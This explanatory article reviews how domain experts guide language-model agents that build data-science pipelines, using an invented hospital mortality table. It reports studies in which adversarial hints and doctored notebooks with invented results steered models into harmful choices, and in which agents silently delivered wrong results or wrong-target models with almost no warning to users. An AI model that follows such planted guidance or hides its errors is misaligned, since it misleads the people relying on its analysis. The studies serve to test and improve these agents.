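# Human expert guidance in language-model agents that build data-science pipelines

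## What data-science agents do and what domain experts know

A data-science agent is a language model (a program trained on text to produce text and code) that plans, writes and runs data-processing and modelling code, reads the output and continues from there. It usually produces a pipeline, the sequence of steps from raw records to a trained and evaluated model. People who work at the hospitals, insurers and public offices that hold the raw records know a good deal about them that was never entered in a database. A domain expert is someone, such as a clinician or an underwriter, who knows the field and how its data arose, and who doesn't need to be able to program. The agent seldom finds this knowledge alone, but the expert can provide it before the agent starts (static integration) or while it works (dynamic integration).

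### The agent's loop

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, divide the work into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair. The agent moves back and forth between these. It prints the first rows of a table, plans a join, writes the code, runs it, reads what comes back and perhaps changes the plan. Zhou and colleagues write a whole run as

(a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R

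where aᵢ is an action such as running a piece of code, Dᵢ is the state of the data afterwards, oᵢ is the output that returns to the model, and R is the final product. The important detail is that oᵢ gives only a partial view of Dᵢ. After a join of two million rows the output may be ten rows and a row count. A mistake elsewhere in the table carries through every later step, and the model never reads it unless some later line of code happens to print it.

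Agents usually revise their work in response to two kinds of signal. *Data Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises after an execution error or a low confidence score. Agents that build predictive models also use the model's score. *stratum* (Phani, Strauss and Schelter, 2026) describes agents that run vast numbers of candidate pipelines, guided by how well each predicts held-out data, which is not used in training.

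### One hospital table, six stages

Suppose a hospital wants a model that estimates, 24 hours after admission, the risk that a patient will die during the stay. The 24-hour mark is the prediction time, and the model may use only data that has arrived by then. Here are six invented rows from a dataset of about 20,000.

| Patient | Route | Lactate (mmol/L) | Creatinine (µmol/L) | ICU days | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
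| 101 | 1 | 1.2 | 84 | 0 | no |
| 102 | 1 | – | 71 | 0 | no |
| 102 | 2 | – | 90 | 0 | no |
| 103 | 9 | 6.8 | 152 | 4 | yes |
| 104 | 2 | 2.1 | 1,140 | 2 | no |
| 105 | 9 | – | 118 | 1 | yes |

Lactate rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. "Route" is a code for how the patient came in, and ICU stands for intensive care unit.

*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) splits the pipeline into six stages, and an unsupervised agent might take the table through them as follows. In the first stage, business understanding and data acquisition, the agent reads the request, finds the admissions and laboratory files, and joins them on the patient number. During exploratory analysis, it notices that half the lactate values are missing and that one creatinine value lies far from the rest. During feature engineering, which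 turns raw columns into model inputs, it fills the lactate gaps with the median, deletes the row with the extreme creatinine value, and keeps the route code as a number. For model building and selection, it splits the rows at random into training and test sets, tries several models, and keeps the one that scores best. At the interpretation stage, it reports that ICU days predict death very well. In the last stage, deployment and monitoring, the hospital connects the model to live records and somebody checks whether it keeps working.

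Each of these choices is defensible for some dataset, and the code runs at every step, but the resulting model is useless to the hospital. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 45 agents and found that most concentrate on exploration and modelling and neglect business understanding, deployment and monitoring. Neglecting business understanding matters most here, because that is the stage where someone would have asked what the columns mean.

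### What an expert sees in the same table

The route code is the simplest case. In many datasets a 9 means "unknown", but a ward clerk could explain that in this hospital it marks a transfer from another hospital, usually of a patient too ill for the first one to keep. An agent that recodes 9 as missing discards a legitimate predictor, and it can't tell from the rows alone which meaning is correct.

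A nurse knows that the hospital fills in the ICU days column at discharge, so on the first day nobody can know that patient 103 will spend four days in intensive care. Using the column is leakage, which means that a model uses information that would be unavailable in real use, or that passes from test data into training data. The second kind can happen with patient 102, who has two stays. A random split may put one stay in the training data and the other in the test data, which inflates the test score because the model was trained on data from the same patient. Saveliev, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots*, illustrate both faults with clinical data. A language-model assistant asked to predict "Event Status" kept the column "Alive Status" among its inputs, and such assistants do not automatically combine repeated records of one patient.

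Then there are the blanks. Doctors in this hospital order a lactate test when a patient looks ill, so a blank often means that a doctor saw no cause for alarm. Statisticians separate three situations:

- Values are missing completely at random when the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory drops a tube.
- They are missing at random, a confusing name, when the gap depends only on things the table does record, such as age.
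- They are missing not at random when it depends on the absent value itself or on something unrecorded, such as the doctor's impression.

Filling in missing values with the median may be tolerable in the first situation. In this table, it assigns a slightly raised lactate to patients a doctor thought were too well to need the test, and it erases the information that no test was ordered.

The creatinine value of 1,140 is an outlier. A kidney specialist would recognise it as a sign of kidney failure in a patient due for dialysis. On another row, the same value might be a typing error for 114.0, and a rule based on percentiles cannot distinguish the two. Saveliev and colleagues warn that such rules can remove extreme laboratory values that point to a serious underlying condition.

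The six rows do not show two other problems, label noise and distribution shift. Label noise means errors in the recorded outcome, such as when a clerk picks "discharged home" from a menu for someone who died. Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. For example, if the laboratory switches creatinine from micromoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, a normal reading of 88 becomes 1.0.

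### How the scores work

Suppose 10 of 100 test patients die, and the model flags 8 patients, 6 of whom die. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of deaths that the model flags, 6/10 or 0.60. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low.

These three depend on the cut-off above which the model raises a flag, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. If two patients who died have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survivors have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the model orders five of the six pairs correctly (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. If the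 ICU column leaks into the model and raises the 0.4 to 0.7, the model orders all six pairs correctly and gets a perfect AUROC of 1.0, even though it cannot work on the first day.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC of roughly the share of patients who die, 0.10 in this example, so 0.4 can be respectable for a rare outcome. The C-index (concordance index) extends AUROC to the time until an event. It is calculated from pairs of patients for whom it is clear who died first, and is the share of those pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died first.

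### Errors that leave the code running

Some mistakes stop the program with an error message, which often shows where the problem is. *DSAEval* (2026) found agents calling library functions that do not exist or that newer versions have removed. Other mistakes produce no message. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three files of hourly geomagnetic measurements that have no header row. The usual loading function treats the first row of data as column names, and the merge that follows produces a valid table that is 260 times too long. Classifications of agent errors do not always separate the two kinds. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) puts a missing import, a wrong join key and a faulty train/test split in one category, although only the missing import is sure to stop the code.

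Silent errors, in which an agent returns a wrong result that looks normal, are common. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs of DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans, and found silent errors in 405 of these failures (69.8%). *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested a small model on 100 database questions; 84% of its queries ran, but only 20% returned the right answer. Of the right answers, 55% failed a check of the computation behind them, so some were probably luck. In the paper's clinical example of a silent error, the agent defines a patient group by visit dates when the question was about diagnosis dates.

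Agents can also misread the task. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) gave five agents prediction tasks in which either of two columns could have been the target. The agents built a working model for the wrong column in 39–63% of cases, and at most 4% of final answers included a warning that would have let the user correct the mistake.

Better models will not necessarily make these errors easier to see. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) sorts 200 failures from two models by cause. Wrong analysis logic was the largest group for the stronger model, GPT-5.5, at 44.0% of its failures. The weaker model, Kimi-K2.6, had proportionally more crashes and other run-time failures. As crashes become rarer, error messages reveal a smaller share of failures.

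That leaves the score, which is a poor way to detect errors for two reasons. First, most silent errors lower it, but the agent has no independent estimate of what it should have been. An AUROC of 0.74 may reflect a hard problem or a ruined lactate column. Second, leakage raises the score, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring pipeline will tend to keep one with a leak. Saveliev and colleagues object to planning methods that explore many pipelines and reward predictive performance, since a branch with a leak receives an artificially high reward.

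Automatic checks help with part of this. In the geomagnetic case, a simple rule caught the bad merge by flagging any table that grew more than fivefold. Yan and colleagues built a system, RADAR, that compares each operation with what the agent has observed in the data. Over 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Among delivered results, wrong transformations fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but wrong scope or selection of data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Row counts can't show whether the right rows were selected, because that depends on what the rows represent.

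### A taxonomy of data problems

Saveliev and colleagues listed twelve data problems from the literature on machine learning in healthcare. They grouped the problems by whether they lie in the format of the data, the statistics of the training data, or the statistics of the test data. The hospital examples below are again invented.

| Group | Problem | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Multiple measurements | Patient 102 has two rows |
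| | Multiple files | Admissions and laboratory results arrive separately |
| | Inconsistent data | Two laboratories use different units |
| | Data extraction | Smoking history appears only in free-text notes |
| | Feature redundancy | Age and year of birth are both columns |
| Training data | Outliers | A creatinine of 1,140 |
| | Label leakage | ICU days |
| | Missingness | Blank lactate values |
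| | Noisy labels | A death entered as a discharge |
| | Data valuation | Poor records from one ward make the model worse |
| Test data | Subgroup challenges | The model does badly on dialysis patients |
| | Data shift | A new analyser gives higher readings |

Software can find many of these problems without help, since spotting a gap or an extreme takes only arithmetic, but deciding what to do about them is harder. Saveliev and colleagues argue that filling in values or correcting labels requires understanding the context, so an expert should oversee it. They do not present the list as exhaustive, and it has no separate entry for a code with an undocumented meaning, like the 9 in the route column.

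### How far agents automate the work

Agents now outperform most people when someone has already fixed the outcome and the measure of success. The agent in *Pro² Agent* (2026), with 48 hours per task, beat the median human entrant in 84.0% of the 75 machine-learning competitions in the benchmark MLE-bench and reached medal level in 76.0%. Results are weaker when the agent must work out which records matter. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 210 tasks in the simulated database of a food-delivery company, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8%. Many failed runs applied sound methods to the wrong record. In one task, 24 of them determined a customer's membership from the contract dates, although the contract stays on record for weeks after the benefits lapse. Real databases are probably harder, because this one contains no outdated or contradictory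 tables. The consultants who reviewed it named that as the biggest difference from their customers' systems. On KramaBench, a set of analysis tasks over mixed collections of files, Yan and colleagues report a score of 0.738 for their best agent and 0.768 for human experts. The gap is much wider on the biomedical tasks, where the same agent scored 0.667 and the experts 1.000.

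## Giving the agent expert knowledge before it starts

The simplest way to pass on a clinician's knowledge is to write it down for the agent to read before any code runs. In this approach, called static integration, the expert contributes once, through an instruction, a document or some worked examples, and the agent handles whatever it finds later without further help. Of the five systems that Saveliev and colleagues compared, four accept expert input beforehand, and two of those also accept it during the run.

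### Instructions and data dictionaries

Adding an instruction to the prompt (the text a model receives with its task) takes the least effort from the expert. For example, a ward clerk can explain in ten seconds that route 9 means a transfer. An instruction can state a rule as easily as a fact, but it covers only what its writer had in mind at the time. When several colleagues add many instructions, some may also contradict each other, and nobody might notice until the agent follows the wrong one.

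A data dictionary is more orderly, with one entry per column giving its meaning, unit, allowed codes and sometimes who fills it in and when. Such entries would have explained the route code and exposed the leak in ICU days. Describing six columns takes about an hour, but a hospital database may have hundreds, and often no single person knows them all. Dictionaries are also a poor way to convey procedure. An entry can record that lactate is in mmol/L without explaining how to handle the blanks.

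### A library of past solutions

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DS-Agent*, used expert knowledge without asking any expert for it. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, holds a large stock of reports and code from people who did well in them. Guo and colleagues gathered winning teams' reports and high-scoring code from several recent competitions, had GPT-3.5 summarise the code in words, and stored the results as a library of cases. DS-Agent then works on a new task in five steps:

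1. Retrieve. An embedding model turns the task description τ and each case c into vectors, E(τ) and E(c). The agent keeps the few cases with the highest cosine similarity, cos(E(τ), E(c)).
2. Re-rank. The language model reorders these cases by how useful they look in the light of the last attempt.
3. Reuse. The agent adapts the top case into a plan for the current task.
4. Execute. It writes a script, runs it and fixes the bugs.
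5. Retain. If performance improved, it stores the task and the script as a new case.

After that, the agent returns to step 2 with the new results. Over 12 tasks, Guo and colleagues ranked the best model from each version of the agent, with lower ranks being better. The average rank was 2.08 for the full version, 2.58 without re-ranking, and 3.41 without the library. On 18 other tasks, the agent received the most similar script from its earlier successes and had one attempt to write working code. With GPT-4 it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 60% for the better of two baselines, one with no example and one with a random example. Giving GPT-3.5 more than one example made its results worse, which Guo and colleagues attributed to interference from the extra cases. These models are old, and current agents need less help to write code that runs.

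The library's main advantage is that it requires no work from the expert. It can supply techniques, such as how other people modelled insurance claims, but it contains nothing about the clerks at one hospital. Its weakness is in step 5, where DS-Agent keeps a case only because performance improved and records nothing else about its quality, as Stocker (2026) points out in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*. Such a library could store a script that scores well because of a leak and pass it on to later tasks. Stocker built a version with a quality filter and tried it on two Kaggle competitions. Accuracy was slightly higher on one (0.8147, against 0.8098 without the library), but on the other the agent gained more without the library. These results are too limited to show whether the filter helps.

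### Skill files

A skill is a folder of guidance for one kind of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a file of written instructions, to which the author may add scripts, templates, reference material or worked examples. The agent opens the folder when it seems relevant to the task. A skill can express more than any of the other forms because it can combine a rule with the code that carries it out. It also takes the most work, because someone has to choose what goes in, write the examples and update everything when the laboratory changes its codes.

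Good skills seem to be worth the effort. Li and colleagues ran 87 tasks from eight fields with and without skills supplied by human contributors, using 18 combinations of model and agent software. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science and 14.2 in finance and economics, but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models have seen far more material in training. On three of the combinations, the agents were also tested with skills they wrote themselves before starting, and they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agents never opened the skills they had written, or had confidently written incorrect ones.

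Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, think the benchmark makes skills look more useful than they are. One of its tasks is to identify flood days at river stations, and the three skills provided for it together supply the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues did screen out skills that contained a task's filenames, numbers or expected outputs, but a skill can contain no answers and still fit its task much better than any a user would readily find.

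Liu and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 of the tasks under increasingly difficult conditions. When told to load every relevant skill, it passed 55.4%. When it could choose which skills to load, it passed 51.2%, and it loaded all the relevant ones in only about half its runs. Adding irrelevant skills lowered the pass rate to 43.5%. When it had to search a collection of 34,000 general skills, none made for the task, it passed 38.4%, three points more than with no skills. Two weaker models did worse with skills found this way than with none. An expert writing for one dataset is closer to the easiest of these conditions, provided that her guidance is short and the agent is told to read it.

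### Skill files written by models

Experts are expensive, so a model could write the guidance instead. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) tested this on data-science work. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent wrote one skill for each of four stages, each in a single session with no human editing. Every skill had a note on when to use it, a core procedure, worked examples and reference notes. Huang then deleted sections to see which mattered. The experiment covered 56 tasks, five conditions, nine model configurations and three repetitions, for a total of 7,560 runs. Fixed programs marked each answer right or wrong.

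Overall the skills made no difference. Pass rates in the five conditions ran from 67.3% to 68.5%, and the models did slightly better with no skill (68.3%) than with the full one (67.5%). As a control for length, Huang also tried an equally long skill about setting up office supplies, which scored 66.9%. The stages look different from one another:

| Stage | No skill | Full skill | Core and examples | Core and reference notes | Office supplies |
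|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction (database queries) | 88.9% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Reporting | 97.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Data preparation | 57.1% | 50.8% | 54.8% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Statistical analysis | 29.4% | 28.6% | 30.2% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

The models were already nearly perfect at extraction and reporting. They mostly failed at statistical analysis with or without advice, probably because they struggled with the calculation. Huang found 14 cases in which adding the reference notes turned a pass into a failure, and 8 were in data preparation. One data preparation task required filling missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The notes recommended forward-fill, which copies the value from the row above, for numeric columns with few gaps. With the notes in the prompt, the model followed them and failed. Forward-fill is sensible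 for hourly temperatures, but in a table of people it gives anyone with a missing age the age of the person in the row above.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The drop from 57.1% to 50.8% amounts to 8 of 126 combinations of task and model, and the office-supply text, which contains no competing advice about ages, lowered the score almost as much. Huang also added a sentence giving the task priority over the skill, but this raised the data-preparation score to only 51.6%.

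Huang tested no skills written by experts, so the result can't show that expert advice is useless. A general skill written by a model mostly repeats what models already know, but the meaning of route 9 in one hospital isn't in any model's training data. The gains that Li and colleagues measured with human-supplied skills also suggest that expert advice can help, though many of their tasks were outside data science. Huang's models also answered in a single reply, without running code or seeing its output, and an agent that can check its work might recover from some bad advice. But a general rule can be wrong for a particular table no matter who wrote it, so a statistician who recommended forward-fill for all numeric columns would cause the same trouble as Gemini.

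### When the guidance is wrong

In *AssistedDS*, Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell good advice from bad. They generated ten artificial datasets on subjects such as diabetes, house prices and song popularity, each with 2,000 training rows and 8,000 test rows. They wrote the formulas that determined the outcomes, so they knew which columns mattered. They held back two useful columns from each dataset. A helpful hint described one of these columns, such as a song's tempo in beats per minute, and recommended adding it. An adversarial hint recommended removing a column that the prediction needed.

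Luo and colleagues tested three OpenAI models: o4-mini, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each model received a description of the data, a few sample rows and up to four hints, and wrote one complete script. They repeated this five times per setting. The prompt described the hints as optional. There were five hint conditions: no hints, helpful hints only, adversarial hints only, a mixture, and a mixture with a false note that swapped the labels "helpful" and "misleading". Another model, GPT-4.1, read the scripts and judged which hints each had used.

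| Share of hints used | o4-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial only | 60% | 91% | 100% |
| Mixture: helpful | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixture: adversarial | 61% | 97% | 99% |
| False labels: helpful | 3% | 8% | 96% |
| False labels: adversarial | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even the 60% for o4-mini understates how often it used a single piece of bad advice, which is what a mistaken expert would normally give. In the per-dataset results, it used 92% of adversarial hints that arrived alone and 44% of those that arrived in pairs.

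Adversarial hints alone reduced GPT-4o-mini's performance by as much as 32%. Adding helpful hints often failed to offset the harm from adversarial ones. On the game-revenue data, GPT-4o's root mean squared error (lower is better) was 30.4 with no hints, 14.3 with two helpful hints, and 73.8 with two helpful and two adversarial hints. But in predicting machine failures, GPT-4o did slightly better with the same four-hint mixture than with no hints. o4-mini, which rejected more of the adversarial hints, also did better on average with mixed hints than with none.

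Luo and colleagues also tested guidance from public notebooks (documents that combine code and commentary) for five real Kaggle competitions. They used the four best notebooks for each competition as helpful guidance. To make adversarial ones, they took four of the worst, removed a crucial column, and added an expert-sounding justification and invented results. They concluded that telling models which documents to trust brings only limited improvement, but their detailed results seem to show a larger one. Averaged over the five competitions and three mixtures, GPT-4o used 88% of the adversarial notebooks under the neutral prompt and 7% when the prompt correctly named the bad ones. The rate fell from 75% to 16% for GPT-4o-mini and from 34% to zero for o4-mini. When the labels were false, the models mostly followed them too.

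So these models relied heavily on the prompt's description of a document's reliability and did little to judge the content independently. Newer models may judge better. Some obedience is still desirable. The nurse's advice to "remove ICU days" was right, but it has the same form as an adversarial hint and following it lowers the test score, so a model that refused any advice that lowered its score would refuse this too. The artificial hints also gave the model little to judge by, because each was a recommendation to remove a column, without a reason the model could check against the data.

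### Turning a remark into an instruction

Suppose a clinician at the invented hospital looks down the list of columns and remarks, "Careful with lactate, we don't do it on everybody." This is true, but an agent could respond by dropping the column, filling the gaps or doing nothing, and could describe any of these as careful. To get an instruction out of the remark, someone has to ask which column she means, what should happen to it, why, and when that would be wrong. Her answers might give this:

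| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Column | Lactate, in mmol/L: the first result available within 24 hours of admission |
| Rule | Leave the blanks blank. Add a column called "lactate status", with "tested" where there is a value and "not ordered" where there is none. Do this in both the training and the test data. |
| Reason | Doctors order the test when a patient looks ill, so a blank usually means that nobody was worried. |
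| Exception | If a transferred patient (route 9) has no value, enter "unknown". The first hospital may have done the test, and its results don't reach this file. |

A short program can now check the agent's work without any medical knowledge. It checks that the lactate column has the same number of blanks as before, that each row has one of the three statuses, and that no transferred patient is marked "not ordered". The correct statuses for the six rows of the hospital table are tested, not ordered, not ordered, tested, tested and unknown. The last row is patient 105, who arrived by transfer without a lactate value and died. Without the exception for transferred patients, this patient would be marked "not ordered", which would imply that no doctor had been worried about them.

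The rule mentions both the training and test data because models can change one and leave out the other. In a bike-rental competition, Luo and colleagues traced 107 crashed runs to scripts that followed a notebook's advice to drop two columns from the training data but left them in the test data. The rule also names a single column so that models don't apply it to others, as they did with the forward-fill advice.

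Passing all these checks shows that the agent followed the instruction, but the clinician may still be mistaken. The agent can use the training data to test the clinician's reason for the rule. If a blank means that nobody was worried, then among patients who were not transfers, those without a test should die less often than those with one. If they die more often, the agent should report that before it builds anything on the rule.

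### What the expert has to foresee

All of this depends on the clinician having thought of lactate. With static integration, she must anticipate problems before anyone has explored the data, and Saveliev and colleagues observe that experts find it hard to assess a dataset for every kind of fault. She may not think to explain what route 9 means, because everyone on the ward already knows. If the laboratory changed its creatinine units in March, she may not have noticed, because she reads one result at a time with the unit printed beside it.

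Writing down everything that might matter is a poor solution. It takes a lot of the expert's time, and Li and colleagues found that skills with at most three modules worked better than larger or exhaustive ones. An agent that plots creatinine by month, however, will find the jump in March within minutes. It then needs to ask the expert whether the patients or the units changed, but she finished writing her instructions before the agent started.

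## Letting the expert correct the agent while it works

When the agent finds the jump in creatinine, someone who knows the laboratory has to be available to explain it. Dynamic integration means taking expert input during the run and letting it change the plan or undo steps the agent has already taken. Many decisions can't be made before the run. In *IDA-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew on interviews with a kidney specialist, a clinical psychologist, an economist and a finance director to conclude that cleaning values and building variables depend more on experience than any other part of data analysis, and that each decision depends on earlier results. For example, an expert might choose the limits for outliers only after seeing how the values are distributed.

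The five systems that Saveliev and colleagues compared, which include their own, CliMB-DC, differ in when they accept expert input:

| System | How it works | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Several agents converse to solve a task | no | no |
| DS-Agent | Adapts past solutions from a library | yes | no |
| Data Interpreter | Divides the work into a graph of linked tasks | yes | no |
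| OpenHands | Runs general-purpose software agents | yes | yes |
| CliMB-DC | Builds clinical prediction models | yes | yes |

A "yes" in the last column means a person can intervene, not that intervening has much effect. OpenHands and CliMB-DC get the same mark, although Saveliev and colleagues say elsewhere that OpenHands has no built-in tools for diagnosing problems such as missing or noisy data.

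### Why a chat box is not enough

Suppose the nurse joins the chat an hour into the run and mentions that the hospital fills in ICU days at discharge. Deleting that column may not be enough. If the agent has already used it, along with the other columns, to estimate missing lactate values, those estimates still contain information from discharge. The agent then has to return to the table as it was before it filled the gaps, remove ICU days, and redo every later step. This requires a stored copy of the earlier data and a plan the agent can rewrite, and the nurse's remark has to be able to trigger both the return to that copy and the change of plan.

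Agents do not reliably act on the expert's remarks. In one session that Li and colleagues recorded, the user recommended compressing two groups of text variables separately before combining them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not follow the advice and submitted results from its earlier model. In another session, DeepSeek-R1 submitted a median as its prediction in the first round and kept using medians for the rest of the conversation.

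*LAMBDA* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat-based system with two agents. The "programmer" writes code from the user's instruction and runs it. If the code crashes, the "inspector" suggests a fix based on the code and the error message. They repeat this until the code runs or they reach a maximum number of attempts, after which the user can edit and run the code herself. A clinician who doesn't program can't use that option. She can still type another instruction but has to notice the problem first, because the inspector acts only on error messages.

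Sun and colleagues found that LAMBDA tends to delete rows with missing values, although it can fill them in if the user asks. In the hospital table, it would delete the three of six rows that lack a lactate test. The code would run without an error, so the inspector would not step in. The remaining patients would mostly be people a doctor had worried about.

An expert can notice more if the system shows her each change. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Domain Expert Inclusion* (Shih, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) describes CellSync, which connects a data scientist's notebook to a dashboard for the domain expert. Whenever the data scientist runs code that changes a table, a language model summarises the code in plain words. The dashboard shows the summary beside a grid of nine rows and nine columns, chosen to cover as many of the changes as possible. Each changed cell shows its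 old and new values, and the expert can comment on any change.

Shih and colleagues tested CellSync with ten pairs, each made up of a data scientist and an expert in education or public health. The experts questioned several operations. For instance, those in public health objected to filling in patients' missing region because healthcare differs so much between regions of the United States. Many participants found the dashboard hard to learn. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the models improved. CellSync stores every version of the dataset. The expert's comment goes to a human data scientist, who decides how to respond and writes the new code. In a system without a data scientist, software has to do both.

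### How CliMB-DC goes back

CliMB-DC saves the state of the project as it works. Saveliev and colleagues write the state at time t as

S(t) = {D(t), H(t), P(t), M(t), T(t)}

and its five parts might look like this in the hospital:

| Part | Contents | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The current data | The table after the agent has filled the lactate gaps |
| H | The history, including expert feedback | The nurse's remark about ICU days |
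| P | The plan | Choose variables, then train a model |
| M | A record of completed work | "Joining the files: done" |
| T | The available tools | A program for filling in missing values |

Two agents use this state. The coordinator reads it and writes the plan, and the worker turns the plan into code that changes the data. Both run on the same language model but have different instructions, tools and memory. The expert talks to the system in ordinary language and can also tell it to go back to an earlier point.

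The coordinator builds a plan by choosing episodes from a library that the developers wrote. Each episode covers one task, such as summarising the data. It contains detailed instructions for the worker, including when to consult the user, and may also contain advice for the coordinator on when to use it. CliMB-DC therefore has a good deal of static guidance about data science before a clinician gives any input.

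The process runs as follows:

1. Start. The system stores the raw data, the tools and an initial plan.
2. Observe. The coordinator reviews the latest state, including results, measures of data quality and anything the expert has said.
3. Look back. If an earlier step now seems wrong, the coordinator restores the state from before that step and returns to step 2. This is backtracking.
4. Look ahead. Otherwise, it checks whether each of the next few episodes is still necessary and appropriate. It can reorder, remove, add or change them.
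5. Execute. The worker writes and runs code until the episode is complete, and rewrites any code that crashes.
6. Save. The system stores the new state and returns to step 2.

The published algorithm repeats this until it has "converged", a term it does not define. Saveliev and colleagues also express the coordinator's part, steps 2 to 4, as a probability:

P(plan | past states) = Σ_O P(O | last state) × [Σ_β P(β | O) × P(plan | β, O)]

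Here O is what the coordinator observes, and β is its decision about going back. The sums run over every possible observation and decision, but in practice the coordinator makes one of each, and the system does not calculate the sums. The formula is useful mainly for showing what depends on what. The expert's feedback enters through O, and both later stages depend on O, so if the coordinator misunderstands the nurse when it observes the state, neither looking back nor looking ahead will correct the mistake.

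None of the six steps requires the system to ask the expert anything. An episode may include an instruction for the worker to consult her, but the algorithm would still run if she were absent.

### An example with fewer than 50 rows

Saveliev and colleagues illustrate backtracking with a dataset that has missing values. The system first deletes every incomplete row, which leaves fewer than 50 rows, too few for the later steps. It then restores the earlier table and fills in the missing values instead.

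Deleting incomplete rows can shrink a table surprisingly fast. Suppose there are 130 patients and 20 columns, and each value has a 5% chance of being missing, independently of the others. The chance that a row is complete is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so roughly 47 rows survive. The run would then go like this:

| State of the data | Rows | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded, with gaps | 130 | Plans to delete incomplete rows |
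| Incomplete rows deleted | 47 | Sees that fewer than 50 remain and restores the loaded table |
| Loaded, with gaps | 130 | Reads in the history that deletion failed, and plans to fill the gaps |
| Gaps filled | 130 | Continues with the next episode |

The history has to survive the restoration, or the coordinator might delete the same rows again.

This example does not need an expert, because a row count is enough to trigger the backtracking. The hospital's dataset has about 20,000 rows, and deleting those without a lactate value would leave about 10,000, which is still above any sensible minimum row count. Filling the gaps, the system's second choice, would also be wrong, because a blank usually means that no doctor was worried. The clinician would have to explain this, and the coordinator would have to restore the table with its blanks and replace the filling episode with one that adds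 the "lactate status" column. This would test dynamic integration harder than the published example does, because the reason for backtracking comes from outside the data.

### Why not search for the best score?

An alternative is to try many pipelines and keep the best. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from game-playing programs, treats each sequence of steps as a branch of a tree. It explores branches partly at random and uses a reward to judge which are promising. Saveliev and colleagues give three reasons for not using it here.

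Their main objection is that a search for the highest score tends to keep a pipeline with a leak. More searching makes this worse because it gives the program more chances to find such a pipeline.

The other two objections concern computation and the expert's time. A half-cleaned table has no obvious score, so the program must train and test a complete model to judge each branch. If an expert judges the branches instead, she has to review many of them. At five minutes each, 200 pipelines would take almost 17 hours. Saveliev and colleagues argue that data processing mostly follows a known order, so it makes more sense to follow that order and go back when a step fails.

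The argument about leakage is convincing, but it applies to searching before anyone has checked the columns. If the nurse rules out the ICU-days column at the start, no branch can use it, and the scores of the remaining branches mean more. CliMB-DC works somewhat like this. Once the data are ready, it can pass them to AutoPrognosis, a program that tries several models and compares their scores. Saveliev and colleagues did not test tree search. They present the comparison as conceptual and say that neither OpenHands nor Data Interpreter uses it.

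### What the experiments isolate

Saveliev and colleagues tested CliMB-DC on lung cancer, a liver disease, prostate cancer and, outside medicine, mortgage defaults. In the medical tasks they compared it with Data Interpreter, OpenHands and LAMBDA. Every system used the same version of GPT-4o, and results are averages over five runs unless stated otherwise. For each system they reported a score, whether the results were valid, and how often each kind of failure occurred. Results with a leak counted as invalid even if the score was high.

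They also ran two ablations, removing parts of the system to see what each contributes. One removed the coordinator, and the other removed both the coordinator and the specialised tools. On the lung cancer and liver disease tasks, the full system gave valid results in every run, but neither reduced version did so without help. The coordinator therefore seems to matter, although removing it may also remove the episodes that tell the worker to look for leaks and ask about them.

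Neither ablation removes the expert. The tables of medical results list no human assistance for CliMB-DC, but the transcripts in the appendix show a person answering its questions. In the lung cancer task, the system flagged two columns as possible leaks of the outcome, and the user told it to remove them. In the liver disease task, it found that patients had several rows each. The user chose to keep each patient's last visit and, after the code failed, supplied the correct name of the patient column. The transcripts identify this person only as "User", so it is unclear whether a clinician was involved.

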